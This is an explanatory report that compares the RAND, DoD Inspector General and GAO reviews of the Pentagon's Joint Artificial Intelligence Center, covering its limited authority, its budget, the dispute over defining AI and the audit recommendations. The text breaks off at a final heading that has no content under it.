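# RAND, DoD Inspector General and GAO assessments of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center

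## What the center was asked to do, and who reviewed it

The US Department of Defense (DoD) set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 as its central office for artificial intelligence (AI). The center's job was to speed up the military's use of AI and coordinate the AI projects already under way across the department. In 2022, DoD absorbed it into a successor, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO).

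Three bodies outside the center assessed it. The RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), which relied mainly on interviews. The DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, published *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the last main review, *Artificial Intelligence* (2022). All three encountered a mismatch between the center's tasks and its position. The tasks covered the whole department, but the services (the Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force) held most of the money and programs, so the center had to win their cooperation.

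### The founding memo

Patrick Shanahan, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, created the center in a memo dated 27 June 2018 and placed it under Dana Deasy, the department's Chief Information Officer (DoD CIO). The trade outlet MeriTalk reported that DoD had roughly 600 AI projects at the time.

According to the National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018), a law firm's summary of the memo, Shanahan gave the center four tasks. It would run National Mission Initiatives, large efforts to apply AI to related, urgent problems that several parts of the military share. It would build a common foundation of tools, data, reusable technology and expertise for the whole department, a plan later called the Joint Common Foundation. It would work with industry, universities and allies. With the Office of the Secretary of Defense, it would also develop a governance framework, the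 rules that set direction, standards and investment priorities for AI across DoD.

Shanahan also required components (the services, agencies and other parts of DoD) to "coordinate" with the CIO on every AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, according to *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (Breaking Defense, 2018). Services and agencies remained responsible for their own smaller projects, and DoD would review the threshold every year. Google's first contract for Project Maven, a program that uses AI to pick out objects in surveillance video, was worth $9 million, so an initiative built around a contract of that size could fall below the threshold.

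Accounts of the rule differ. According to the National Law Review, components coordinate with the JAIC rather than the CIO, which makes little practical difference because the center reported to the CIO. The differences in how the accounts describe the JAIC's authority matter more. FedScoop reported that the JAIC had to vet any project above the threshold, and Breaking Defense wrote of "oversight" over almost all of the department's AI work. The phrases that the press and the law firm quoted from the memo are milder. Components "coordinate" on large initiatives and are "highly encouraged to collaborate" with the center.

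A duty to coordinate obliges components to consult the center, but it does not give the center directive authority (the power to order other parts of DoD to start, change or stop a program) or budget authority (the power to steer or withhold their spending on AI). Deasy seems to have accepted this. FedScoop reported that he expected to judge the center by its ability to attract components to its shared tools and infrastructure, and that he thought the services were "really keen on that". Larry Lewis, an analyst at the research organization CNA, read the memo similarly and told Breaking Defense that it described "not an overly centralized process". Tarraf and colleagues later concluded that DoD had failed to give the center the authorities it needed for its mandate.

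According to the DoD Inspector General, part of the center's mission was to keep an account of DoD's AI initiatives so that components could coordinate and work together. The $15 million rule could not produce that account on its own because it did not cover smaller projects. In April 2021, nearly three years after it was established, the center sent Congress its first AI inventory, a department-wide list of projects.

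### The AI strategy and Section 238

DoD delivered its 2018 AI strategy to Congress in the same month as the founding memo and released a public summary on 12 February 2019. In the summary the Department of Defense calls the JAIC the "focal point" for carrying out the strategy. More work came with the title. The DoD Inspector General sorted the center's responsibilities by origin, and those that come from the strategy include:

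- delivering AI for key mission areas, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance;
- setting up a central repository of AI tools, so that components could develop and experiment on their own;
- cultivating an AI workforce;
- working with companies, universities and allies;
- leading in military ethics and AI safety.

The strategy thus assumed that much of the development would happen outside the center. The role of focal point made the JAIC responsible for the result but gave it no new power over the components that would produce it.

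Congress set its own requirements in Section 238 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, less than seven weeks after the founding memo. It gave the Secretary of Defense one year to name a senior official with principal responsibility for coordinating AI work. The official had to draw up a detailed strategic plan for developing AI and moving it into operational use, speed up the fielding of AI, work on ethical and legal policies, and write classification guidance, which tells staff what information about AI projects they must keep secret.

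These duties came with modest powers. Under the US Code's *Research and development projects* (2020), which includes amendments up to January 2021, the official governs AI policy by "regularly convening appropriate officials" from across the department. The official must also ensure that the services' AI programs are consistent with the priorities set under the section, but Congress did not specify what happens if a service disagrees.

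Section 238 also gave the Secretary a year to settle a definition of AI for use within DoD. Congress did supply a description of its own, though only for the purposes of the section, and it consists of five alternatives. The first covers any artificial system that performs tasks in varying and unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight, or that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data. The others take in:

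- systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, planning, learning or physical action;
- systems designed to think or act like a human;
- techniques, such as machine learning, that approximate a cognitive task;
- systems designed to act rationally, including software agents and robots.

Much military software could fall under one of these headings, so DoD still had to decide where to draw its own boundary. RAND and the Inspector General later disagreed about whether a single definition was worth having.

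The senior official's remaining duty was to study advances in AI and DoD's competitiveness in the field within a year. In subsection 238(e), which Tarraf and colleagues reprint, Congress also asked for recommendations that DoD could act on soon, including how to organize the department for AI, recruit and keep talented people, and make the most of research and commercial progress. The official had to consult experts in DoD, other federal agencies, universities and industry.

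Congress let the Secretary choose the senior official. DoD did not formally give the role to the JAIC director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, until 2 October 2019, seven weeks after the legal deadline and 15 months after the founding memo. In the meantime, the center's responsibilities were unclear. The memo had asked it for a governance framework, but the law assigned the plan, the classification guidance and the study to the senior official, whom DoD had not yet designated. The law assigned the definition to the Secretary, although the DoD Inspector General counted it among the center's responsibilities.

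After the designation, the JAIC director had five months, until March 2020, to present a formal DoD policy on AI, spell out who was responsible for what under Section 238, and develop a governance structure to carry out the AI strategy and a February 2019 presidential order on AI. He shared the task with the technical director for machine learning and AI, who worked in a separate office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. The center missed the deadline.

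### Staff, money and first projects

Patrick Shanahan identified at least 27 positions that the center would need to fill. At first, staff on loan from elsewhere in DoD filled them for up to six months at a time. The DoD Inspector General reported that the JAIC's deputy director expected this constant turnover to make it difficult for the center to meet its mission requirements. The center therefore put much of its early effort into hiring permanent staff.

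The center's budget grew from $89 million in fiscal year 2019 to $242.5 million in 2020 and $278.2 million in 2021, according to GAO, for a total of about $610 million. For comparison, DoD's own research agency, DARPA, announced a multiyear, $2 billion campaign of AI research in September 2018. The center's 2021 budget equals about a third of the $841 million DoD requested for AI development that year. But a JAIC official told GAO that the request did not include all of the department's investments in AI, so the center's true share of DoD's AI spending was lower by an unknown amount.

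One of the center's first projects applied AI to disaster relief, aiming to save lives and limit damage. Another, on predictive maintenance, used data analysis to estimate how much working life a component had left.

In January 2021 Congress strengthened the center's position somewhat by having the director report directly to the Deputy Secretary. It also let the center sign new contracts of its own, worth up to $75 million, through fiscal year 2025, though the services kept control of their own purchases. Congress also told the Secretary to issue regulations ensuring that the director could find, access and reuse data and models held by the services.

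### The three reviewers

RAND did its study through its National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research and development center. This is a type of private organization that does research for government sponsors on a standing basis. Jack Shanahan requested the study in December 2018 and the JAIC sponsored it, so the main subject of the assessment was also the client. RAND describes the assessment as independent. In January 2019, its researchers met the congressional staff who had drafted Section 238 to learn what they wanted from the study clause. Tarraf and colleagues write that they worked "in the spirit of" that clause. The careful wording fits, because the clause assigned the study to a senior official and Shanahan did not yet hold that post. The client may follow or ignore the advice in a study of this kind.

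The Inspector General is part of DoD but audits the department's managers independently. Auditors address each recommendation to a named official, send out a draft, and include the written replies in the final report. In the 2020 audit, the DoD CIO replied on behalf of the JAIC director. The auditors label a recommendation "unresolved" if management has not agreed to act or has offered nothing that would address the problem, "resolved" once the two sides have agreed on an acceptable action, and "closed" only after the auditors verify that management has taken that action. Officials in the 2020 audit had 30 days to respond on unresolved recommendations and 90 days to document progress on resolved ones.

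This procedure makes it hard for a manager to quietly drop a recommendation, but the auditors cannot compel the department to act, and neither can RAND or GAO. A manager who disagrees can leave a recommendation unresolved, and the auditors' next step is to ask for further comments.

In its report on the defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2021, the House Armed Services Committee asked GAO to assess DoD's resources, capabilities and plans for AI. GAO addressed its findings to congressional committees and its recommendations to DoD, which may accept or reject them. GAO's influence comes from the committees, which write the laws and budgets under which DoD operates. On a public web page for the 2022 review, GAO records what DoD has done about the recommendations and judges whether those actions meet their intent. When the review appeared in March 2022, DoD was preparing to close the JAIC,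 and GAO directed its recommendation on the AI inventory to both the JAIC director and the new Chief Digital and AI Officer.

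## RAND's interview study of December 2019

### How the center came to commission the study

Breaking Defense pointed out that the study clause in Section 238 did not specify who should write the report. JAIC director Jack Shanahan hired RAND before DoD named him its senior official for AI, and RAND's researchers started work on 21 December 2018. The report was due on 13 August 2019, but DoD obtained an extension to 26 November.

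The congressional staff who had drafted the clause told RAND that they wanted an inward look at whether DoD was in a position to build and buy AI, although the clause's call for a review of DoD's "competitiveness" in AI reads like a request for a comparison with China or Russia. The JAIC, which sponsored the study, also asked for an inward look. According to Tarraf and colleagues, the congressional staff also wanted an approach that could be reused for other technologies. They thought some "myth busting" might be useful, but did not want another catalogue of AI programs because they already had plenty.

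RAND's overall conclusion that DoD was "significantly challenged" in every area examined is therefore not a comparison with other militaries, and it could have been true even if DoD had been ahead of all of them.

### Interviews, case studies and a spending review

RAND asked how well DoD could build or buy, test, field and maintain AI "at scale", meaning throughout the department rather than in prototypes and isolated uses. It divided the question into six dimensions:

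- organization: strategy, resources, and who has authority over what;
- advancement: research, prototypes and testing;
- adoption: buying, fielding and maintaining AI, and changing how people work so that they can use it;
- innovation: the internal culture, and ways to bring in outside ideas;
- data: the data themselves, the rules for using them, and the computing infrastructure;
- talent: recruiting, keeping and developing skilled people.

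The researchers held 102 interviews: 59 in DoD, nine in other federal bodies, 25 in industry and nine at universities. Each took about an hour. Interviewers had prepared questions but could depart from them, and they took notes instead of recording. To encourage candor, they promised not to name or quote anyone. RAND approached technology firms, defense contractors and consultancies, as well as investment banks and hospitals. Like DoD, investment banks use AI for a broad range of purposes, and hospitals depend on a patchwork of computer systems from several contractors.

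The interviews produced several hundred pages of notes, which the team sorted by topic with a set of codes. One person applied the detailed codes for each dimension, which kept the coding consistent but left no measure of whether a second reader would have sorted the notes the same way. RAND also rarely reports how many interviewees held a given view.

RAND supplemented the interviews with six historical case studies. They covered DoD's past work on AI, software development, preparation for cyber operations, adoption of drones, the Cold War "offset strategy" of countering Soviet numbers with better technology, and Big Safari, an Air Force program known for acquiring equipment quickly. RAND also reviewed DoD's AI spending, using raw data from the 2019 and 2020 budgets, but those findings are in an annex that is not public, so outsiders cannot check them.

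### What RAND found at the center

Tarraf and colleagues summarized the JAIC's mission as scaling AI and its impact across DoD, and found that the center lacked five things it would need to carry out that mission.

DoD's AI strategy had no baselines or metrics, so DoD could not tell whether the strategy was working, and the center could not show results to the leaders whose support it needed.

The center's role was unclear to people in DoD and to those in industry who had heard of it. Some interviewees wanted it to be a library of good practice, and some wanted a center of excellence with a few specific tasks, such as setting standards for testing. Others wanted a more powerful agency reporting to the Secretary or Deputy Secretary. RAND did not think better publicity would fix the confusion, because DoD itself had not decided what the center was for.

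The JAIC also lacked directive and budget authority. Suppose, for example, that the Navy plans to spend $20 million a year on software that predicts which ship parts will fail, and the JAIC objects because it is already building a similar tool. The Navy must coordinate with the center because the project is above the $15 million threshold. The JAIC can list the project, explain its objection and offer its own tool, but it cannot order the Navy to stop or withhold the $20 million, which is in the Navy's budget. If the Navy is not persuaded, it can carry on, and the director can only ask someone more senior to intervene, starting with the CIO.

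Shanahan was designated senior official after RAND had finished its interviews, but Breaking Defense reported that the director could still give the services only "guidance".

RAND found no five-year road map at the JAIC and thought the center's mission was too vague to base one on. It argued that the JAIC needed an ambitious but precise objective, with goals for each year, so that it could choose projects that served that objective. Without one, the center's National Mission Initiatives risked becoming a collection of unrelated efforts.

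Finally, the center had no long-term funding commitment. RAND was concerned about how far ahead the JAIC could plan, since companies that had succeeded with AI had committed money for years. RAND could not establish whether the JAIC could submit its own requests to DoD's multiyear budget process, and it did not judge whether the center's budget was large enough.

The services' published AI strategies also lacked metrics, and their new AI organizations likewise had limited or unclear powers. A captain, a fairly junior officer, co-led the Air Force's AI team, which RAND took as a sign that the Air Force was not seriously trying to centralize.

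Beyond organization, RAND found weaknesses in testing, data and talent. Nobody inside or outside DoD had reliable methods for showing that AI was safe where failure could kill people, a point raised in 16 interviews. FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report* quotes Danielle Tarraf, the RAND study's lead author, as saying that many applications "are not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems". DoD often failed to store useful data, and staff struggled to access or interpret what it did store. For example, an Army database might give the number of tanks at a base without specifying whether broken ones counted. Poor or missing data had been a main obstacle for both Project Maven and the JAIC's own maintenance project. DoD also had no consistent way to identify its AI specialists. It hired slowly and paid less than industry, though most interviewees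 thought its mission would still attract people.

### Two ways to strengthen the center

RAND's main recommendation, S-1, was that DoD should match authority and resources to the mission of scaling AI. RAND offered two ways to do this.

One option was to give the JAIC authority over the services' AI budgets and workforce. In the invented example, the center could then withhold or redirect the Navy's $20 million. RAND based its case largely on industry, where companies had found that a central organization with long-term money and support from the top helped them spread AI. One interviewee believed that decentralizing too early would have done harm. RAND expected the center's role to last ten years or more and perhaps end once AI had spread through the department.

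The alternative was to create a JAIC council and strengthen the central AI office inside each service. On the council, the center's director would meet an AI leader from each service. The Navy's AI office might then stop the duplicate project, or the council might negotiate a compromise. If neither happened, the director could appeal to the Deputy Secretary, who had the power to decide. Under either plan, RAND wanted the director to appear at least once a year before the Deputy's Management Action Group, where DoD's top civilian and military leaders deal with resource questions.

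RAND offered the council because it recognized that central control ran against recent law. In a reform that took effect in February 2018, Congress had split up the Pentagon's central acquisition office, deliberately weakened its leaders' power over the services and returned much purchasing authority to the services. RAND thought giving the JAIC control of service budgets would probably need help from Congress, whereas DoD could set up the council on its own. It conceded that DoD, with its historically independent services, may resemble a conglomerate more than a single large company.

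That concession weakens the evidence from industry. A chief executive can impose a central AI office on a company's divisions, but a JAIC director would be competing with services that have their own leaders, budgets and supporters in Congress. RAND wrote only that there was "value in, if not strict necessity of," a centralized effort. If DoD adopted neither plan, RAND thought the center could still make progress, though more slowly, by setting policy and standards.

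The other ten recommendations were more specific:

- The JAIC should write a five-year road map with baselines and metrics, concentrating first on administrative uses of AI.
- The services' AI organizations should write road maps of their own.
- The JAIC and its partners should regularly review AI investments across DoD.
- The JAIC should hold a regular technical workshop on DoD's AI programs.
- DoD should advance the science and practice of testing AI, with the JAIC coordinating.
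- Every funded AI project should have a budget for testing.
- DoD agencies should bring researchers, developers and operators together.
- DoD should treat data as a critical resource, and collect and share more of them.
- The chief data officer should consider releasing some data sets to outside AI researchers.
- DoD should make it easier for AI specialists to move between military, civilian and outside jobs, and be more open about its work.

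### The 2019 forecast

RAND also tried to temper expectations about how soon AI would be widely used. It distinguished enterprise AI, for office work such as managing finances or health records, from mission-support AI, such as Project Maven, and operational AI, which has to work in combat. A later summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), estimated that investments begun in 2019 could lead to deployment at scale within five years for enterprise AI, in five to ten years for most mission-support AI, and after more than ten years for most operational AI.

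The evidence on whether RAND's forecast came true is incomplete. In August 2025, after the period RAND had forecast for enterprise AI had ended, the CDAO (2025) still described an "AI-first enterprise" as something DoD "seeks to become". By November 2026, Cameron Stanley, speaking for the office, was claiming that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes", as quoted in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office now supports Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, as an operational program. This fits RAND's forecast for mission-support AI, but RAND was forecasting deployment throughout DoD, and the announcement gives no figures on use.

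The period in which RAND forecast operational AI has not yet begun, though it expected some uses, perhaps in electronic warfare, to arrive earlier. RAND's technical reasoning is more outdated than its dates, because it described systems that engineers tailored to one task and trained on large labeled data sets. It did warn that future AI might not need so much data.

### How far to trust the study

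The JAIC paid for the RAND study, which recommended giving the JAIC more power. Breaking Defense pointed this out at the time, adding that RAND, though respected for independent work, was not known for challenging the premises of DoD's questions. RAND assumed that DoD needed to scale AI rather than adopt a few useful systems, a premise it took from Section 238 and the Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory panel. The case for a powerful central office depends partly on this assumption, which also ruled out a finding that DoD needed less AI.

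The sponsor also excluded ethics because the Defense Innovation Board was already working on AI principles. RAND therefore asked only whether a stronger center would help spread military AI, not whether it would make that AI more responsible.

Access affected whom RAND interviewed, especially in industry, where it had wanted to speak to more companies. It did not interview the intelligence agencies or the national laboratories. Transportation Command was the only combatant command on its list, so RAND heard little directly from the organizations that run military operations.

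Several things count in the study's favor. Four reviewers read it before publication, including one from outside RAND, Frank Kendall, who had led the Pentagon's central acquisition office before the 2018 reform broke it up. RAND also criticized its client, the JAIC. It called the center's objective too vague and reported that interviewees were less enthusiastic about the center's National Mission Initiatives than about its planned shared platform, the Joint Common Foundation.

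The finding on authority also depends less on interviews than the others do, because anyone could check it against the founding memo. RAND's proposed remedy is harder to verify because it relies on what company leaders said had worked for them.

### The response and the fiscal 2021 act

Three months before the report appeared, Shanahan had predicted that 2020 would be "a breakout year" for fielding AI, according to FedScoop. His superior, Dana Deasy, gave the public reply to RAND. Deasy called the report a "thorough and thoughtful critique" and told Breaking Defense that DoD would consider it alongside advice from the Defense Innovation Board and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up.

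Section 232 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 required the center to report directly to the Deputy Secretary, without any "intervening authority." The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C* (2021), guaranteed this arrangement for only two years, but the Deputy Secretary could extend it by notifying Congress. The same section repealed the requirement for the study that RAND had carried out.

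Section 808 set the terms of the center's new contracting power and required DoD to provide at least ten full-time staff from its existing workforce to support it. GAO describes the $75 million cap on new contracts as a total through fiscal year 2025, but the text in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title VII, Section 808* applies the cap to the funds available "in each of" the five fiscal years, which would have allowed up to $375 million in total. Inside Defense also read the cap as annual. The contracting power expired on 1 October 2025.

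These powers overlap only partly with what RAND had requested. The direct line gave the center the high-level access that RAND thought it needed, although the idea of reporting to the Deputy Secretary came from some interviewees and RAND did not recommend it. Congress also required the Secretary to assign AI responsibilities to at least one official in each military department, which resembles a small part of the council plan. But it did not create the council, and instead set up an advisory board of outside experts.

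Congress also did not give the JAIC power over the services' budgets or workforce. In the invented example, the director could now take the objection straight to the Deputy Secretary, and the center could pay a contractor to build a competing tool, but it still could not stop the Navy's project.

Neither section mentions RAND, and the new contracting power may plausibly have come from the JAIC's own complaints. The center complained repeatedly during 2020 about the existing acquisition process, according to C4ISRNET's *Congress wants to boost the prominence of Pentagon’s AI center* (2020). RAND had also described problems with acquisition, but had not recommended giving the center its own contracting authority.

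### From the Deputy Secretary to Research and Engineering

The CDAO inherited the direct reporting line when it replaced the JAIC in 2022, but lost it on 14 August 2025, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed the office under the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering. Feinberg's stated aims included bringing research and deployment closer together and simplifying management. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion".

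Shanahan, by then retired, thought it would signal to the military that AI "isn't a priority". The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into DoD, had once reported to the same Under Secretary, and senior officials reportedly thought the arrangement had "impeded its influence". Congress later had the unit's director report directly to the Secretary.

Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, disagreed with the critics, describing the move in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) as a chance "to move much more quickly". The Research and Engineering office has also gained a team that can waive rules not set by law and raise delays with the Deputy Secretary, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. These powers may help AI projects get past bureaucratic obstacles, but they differ from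 the authority over service budgets that RAND had proposed.

DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, and Newsroom America reports no change in whom the office answers to. Later that month, experts urged the Pentagon to publish more information about the office, as the CDAO had done (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

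## The Inspector General's audit of June 2020

### A changed objective

The DoD Inspector General's auditors originally planned to look for gaps in how DoD governed and protected its AI data and technology, and in who owned the rights to them. When they started work in April 2019, they found that DoD had no department-wide AI governance framework and that individual components were developing and coordinating their own projects. So the auditors instead examined how far DoD had come in developing a framework, and whether components were protecting their AI data from cyber threats. They dropped the question of ownership rights.

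RAND had asked whether DoD was in a position to spread AI. The auditors mostly asked whether officials had done what Congress and the Deputy Secretary had told them to do, which is a narrower question but easier to check. They interviewed officials in the services, the JAIC, the CIO's office and several research organizations, and drew on RAND's report, which came out during the audit. Four of the six elements they wanted in a framework also appear in that report, so the agreement between the two reviews is not fully independent.

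The auditors also tried to count DoD's AI projects. In March 2019, DoD's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office, which analyzes programs and budgets, gave them a list of 456. The office had requested the data almost a year earlier, and the auditors found that some of the projects had since ended. They asked 23 components for current information and counted 446 projects in 18 components. The similar totals do not show that the older list was accurate, because new projects can offset ended ones.

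For the security tests, the auditors sorted the 446 projects into six groups: one for each service, one for defense agencies, and one for research and academia. They put each group in random order and took the first project. If it held no DoD data or did not meet the definition of AI in Section 238, they moved to the next. This gave them four sites run by the services and two run by contractors. One contractor worked for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which counters weapons of mass destruction, and the other for the Strategic Capabilities Office, which develops prototypes.

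### The missed deadline

JAIC officials acknowledged to the auditors that the governance framework would miss its March 2020 deadline. They gave a new date, but the published audit redacts it, as C4ISRNET noted in *Watchdog finds the Pentagon needs to improve artificial intelligence project management* (2020).

The officials blamed the late designation of their director as senior official for AI. They said the center had no authority to coordinate AI activities across DoD until October 2019. They had therefore concentrated on hiring permanent staff, starting the National Mission Initiatives and preparing ethical principles, which DoD adopted in February 2020 on the advice of the Defense Innovation Board.

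This explains only part of the delay. Patrick Shanahan had asked for a governance framework in June 2018, and the center could have drafted one without waiting for the designation. Simpler work had also been late. The CIO was supposed to give the Deputy Secretary a list of the first National Mission Initiatives by 27 July 2018 but delivered it two months late.

The DoD Inspector General expected an effective framework to give DoD "the ability to enforce compliance" with decisions about using and buying technology. But the auditors assigned the framework to the JAIC director, who had no directive authority over the services, and they did not recommend giving him any.

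### Seven recommendations and the CIO's answers

The auditors turned the six elements they found missing into seven recommendations by splitting the task of accounting for AI projects into a baseline inventory and a tracking process. Dana Deasy, the DoD CIO, responded to each recommendation.

| What the auditors wanted | The CIO's answer | Status in June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A standard definition of AI, updated at least once a year | Partly agreed, but wanted to keep the definition in the 2018 AI strategy | Unresolved |
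| A security classification guide for data used and produced in AI projects | Partly agreed, but wanted it to cover only data produced for the projects | Unresolved |
| A baseline inventory of current AI projects | Agreed, and said that a baseline already existed | Resolved |
| A process for tracking projects, with components checking the list | Agreed, and promised portfolio reviews twice a year from mid-2020 | Resolved |
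| A central repository for tools, data, policies and procedures | Agreed, and offered the Joint Common Foundation | Resolved |
| Standards for assessing legal and privacy questions | Partly agreed, and offered standard operating procedures because cases differ | Resolved |
| A strategy for finding similar projects and encouraging collaboration | Agreed, and pointed to new staff and the portfolio reviews | Resolved |

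Deasy wanted to delete "used and" from the recommendation on the classification guide, explaining that when the JAIC used another organization's data without modifying them, it would follow that organization's classification rules. The auditors disagreed, replying that Congress had asked for guidance on all of DoD's AI activities, so a guide limited to the center's own output would be insufficient. Components had also told them that the lack of a guide caused practical problems. The lead engineer on an Army project said it was his biggest governance problem because he could not easily tell when public information used to develop AI became DoD data that needed protection.

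The Marine Corps was also developing a tool to identify marines at risk of suicide, while the Army was using data analysis for suicide prevention. The auditors suggested that the two could build one tool for all the services. In its comments, the Marine Corps wanted to add that they should do so only if it was technically feasible and a better use of money. It said the services routinely coordinated, but it conceded much of the auditors' point by acknowledging that not every project was visible to all of them.

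Several of the "resolved" answers were promises of future action. Deasy cited the same planned portfolio review in reply to three recommendations. He also said that RAND had verified the baseline inventory, although RAND's public report describes a review of AI spending, not a check that the list of projects was complete. Before closing the recommendation on the inventory, the auditors wanted to see the inventory and an explanation of how the JAIC had verified it. They also kept the recommendation on the repository open until the Joint Common Foundation was in place.

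### Whether the audit understated the center's work

Deasy complained that the audit did not fully reflect what the JAIC had done over the past year. He said the center had given the Deputy Secretary an implementation plan for the AI strategy. The plan provided for an executive steering group, a working group and nine subcommittees on subjects such as testing, acquisition and the AI workforce.

Other records partly support him. GAO lists an AI Governance Plan, Version 1.0, dated May 2020, and similarly describes it as a way to carry out the strategy through new governance bodies. It is probably the same plan or a later version. The plan does not contradict the auditors' finding, because they had finished their fieldwork in March, but it existed a month before they published. The steering group was active by 4 March 2020, the date of a memo recording its decisions, and in November 2019 the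 auditors had already received a draft memo to establish the group. They mention that draft only in a timeline at the back, which makes the center's progress look smaller than it was. In August 2020 the JAIC put part of the new structure into practice by launching a subcommittee on AI infrastructure and cybersecurity.

The complaint does not invalidate the recommendations, because someone still has to produce an inventory or a classification guide before a committee can approve it. The auditors replied that the governance framework needed to include the elements they had listed, and they left their recommendations to the center unchanged.

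### The dispute over defining AI

Section 238 required the Secretary of Defense to define AI by August 2019. The auditors found no standard definition in use, and the five components they asked each gave a different one. The Army's AI task force described "an automated system that can learn on its own". The Navy's AI portfolio lead referred to computer systems performing "tasks normally requiring human intelligence". The Strategic Capabilities Office defined AI as "the rapid use of broad information to inform analytic decision making". Taken literally, the Army's definition excludes software that follows rules written by engineers, while the Strategic Capabilities Office's could include a good search engine.

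People working for the same component disagreed as well. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager classed a missile project as AI because it used autonomous technology and algorithms. The project's manager said it was an autonomy project, not AI, because it relied on predefined flight formations. At the Office of Naval Research, a contractor called an unmanned vehicle an AI project, but the office's AI lead considered it an autonomy project that used AI to identify images from its sensors.

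RAND had come out against a single definition six months before the audit appeared. Tarraf and colleagues considered three ways to write one and found a problem with each:

- A definition by aspiration, such as computers doing what normally takes human intelligence, is simple, but it does not help DoD decide which investments count as AI. It also feeds the hype.
- A definition by technique goes out of date. Expert systems, which apply rules written by hand, were once the favored form of AI, and deep learning later took their place.
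- A definition by capability, such as recognizing objects in images, has a similar weakness, because nobody can reliably predict how fast the technology will advance or what people will use it for.

This is a good argument against expecting one sentence to draw a clear and lasting boundary, but it does not show that DoD can manage without a boundary, and RAND did not claim that it could. Tarraf and colleagues wrote that DoD needed to "get a handle on" its AI investments and talent, and that this would take some agreement on what counted as AI for each purpose. They doubted that adopting a department-wide definition would produce that agreement, but did not say what would. Of the 21 interviewees they asked, 11 thought DoD would benefit from a single definition, six did not and four had mixed feelings. Some supporters thought it would help DoD keep track of investments and talent, but several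 interviewees expected the services to interpret any standard definition in their own way.

The auditors openly disagreed with RAND. They argued that DoD had to account for its AI spending before it could govern that spending, and that it could not account for AI projects consistently while each component used its own definition of AI. They accepted that a shared definition would have to change with the technology, so they wanted it updated every year.

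The auditors were right that a department-wide total needs a common counting rule. Suppose the Air Force counts a missile project as AI and the Navy leaves out a similar one. Their combined total would mean very little, because nobody reviewing it could tell whether the Air Force was doing more AI work or just labeling more of its work as AI.

The auditors had weaker evidence that a standard definition would fix this. The Air Force had published its own definition in 2019, and its two managers still disagreed about the missile. The auditors' sampling shows that a broad definition can be usable, since they rejected some projects for failing to meet the one in Section 238. But they were a single team making a small number of decisions, and hundreds of project managers would be less consistent, especially since the definition has five alternative parts and the auditors quoted only the first.

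Deasy agreed that a common definition would improve the accounting, and said that DoD already had one. In January 2019 the JAIC had recommended the definition in the 2018 AI strategy, "the ability of machines to perform tasks that normally require human intelligence", and the steering group had agreed. He thought changing it would be counterproductive and that the steering group should decide whether and when to do so. But he also cited RAND's conclusion that enforcing a DoD-wide definition would probably be neither feasible nor helpful.

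Deasy cited RAND, but its argument counts against the definition he was defending, because its example of an aspirational definition with no practical use is almost word for word the one in the strategy. The auditors noticed that he seemed to support both a standard definition and the case against having one, and they left the recommendation unresolved. He had a better argument against yearly changes to the definition, which would make it harder to compare the count from one year to the next.

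The sources also conflict on whether anyone had told the components about the decision to use the strategy's definition. The auditors wrote that neither the CIO nor the JAIC had passed it on. According to GAO, however, the memo of 4 March 2020 recorded the steering group's approval, and its distribution list included the secretaries of the military departments. Both accounts could be true, since the auditors were finishing their fieldwork that month and a memo to a service secretary may take a long time to reach a laboratory.

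The Navy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency each proposed a solution to the problem of defining AI. The Navy's deputy chief for information warfare warned that a single definition might be too broad and suggested dividing AI into types or tiers by application. If DoD meant to use the definition for funding or oversight, he wanted it to be detailed enough for the services to classify their projects correctly. His suggestion is close to RAND's idea of agreeing on a boundary for each purpose, and the auditors accepted that a single definition could be too broad. Even with tiers, however, officials would still have needed an outer boundary to decide whether the missile belonged in any of them.

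The research director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency worried about cost, fearing that a standard definition of AI would oblige every project, however small or simple, to meet the full set of security standards. The director wanted lighter requirements for the lower tiers. The auditors answered that federal security standards already let organizations tailor their controls to the risk. That answers the objection as far as the written rules go, but any definition that carries obligations can still discourage its own use, because a manager who expects the AI label to bring extra work has a reason to avoid it.

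DoD kept the strategy's definition and was still using it in September 2021, even though Congress had written a different one into law that January for a government-wide AI initiative. Officials told GAO in July 2021 that the audit's governance recommendations, including this one, were closed or resolved. The strategy's definition would not have settled the argument over the missile, because its two managers could still have disagreed about whether flying in formation normally requires human intelligence.

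### Security at the six sites

The auditors found security weaknesses at all six sites, though no site had every one. The weaknesses included poor controls on passwords and logins, too little monitoring of what users did, computers that did not lock when left idle, incomplete scanning for viruses and vulnerabilities, and poor control of physical access. At one facility the master key to the server room was lying on a desk. The auditors blamed components for not checking continually that their controls worked, and contracting agencies for not verifying that contractors met the standards. These findings concern the components and contractors that ran the systems, not the JAIC. The six sites, out of 446 projects, were not a statistical sample, so the findings cannot show how common the problems were across DoD. The Army general responsible for one site made a similar point, adding that the project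 was not handling sensitive data at the time. The auditors replied that it might handle such data later. Some sites fixed problems during the visits or soon afterward.

### What became of the recommendations

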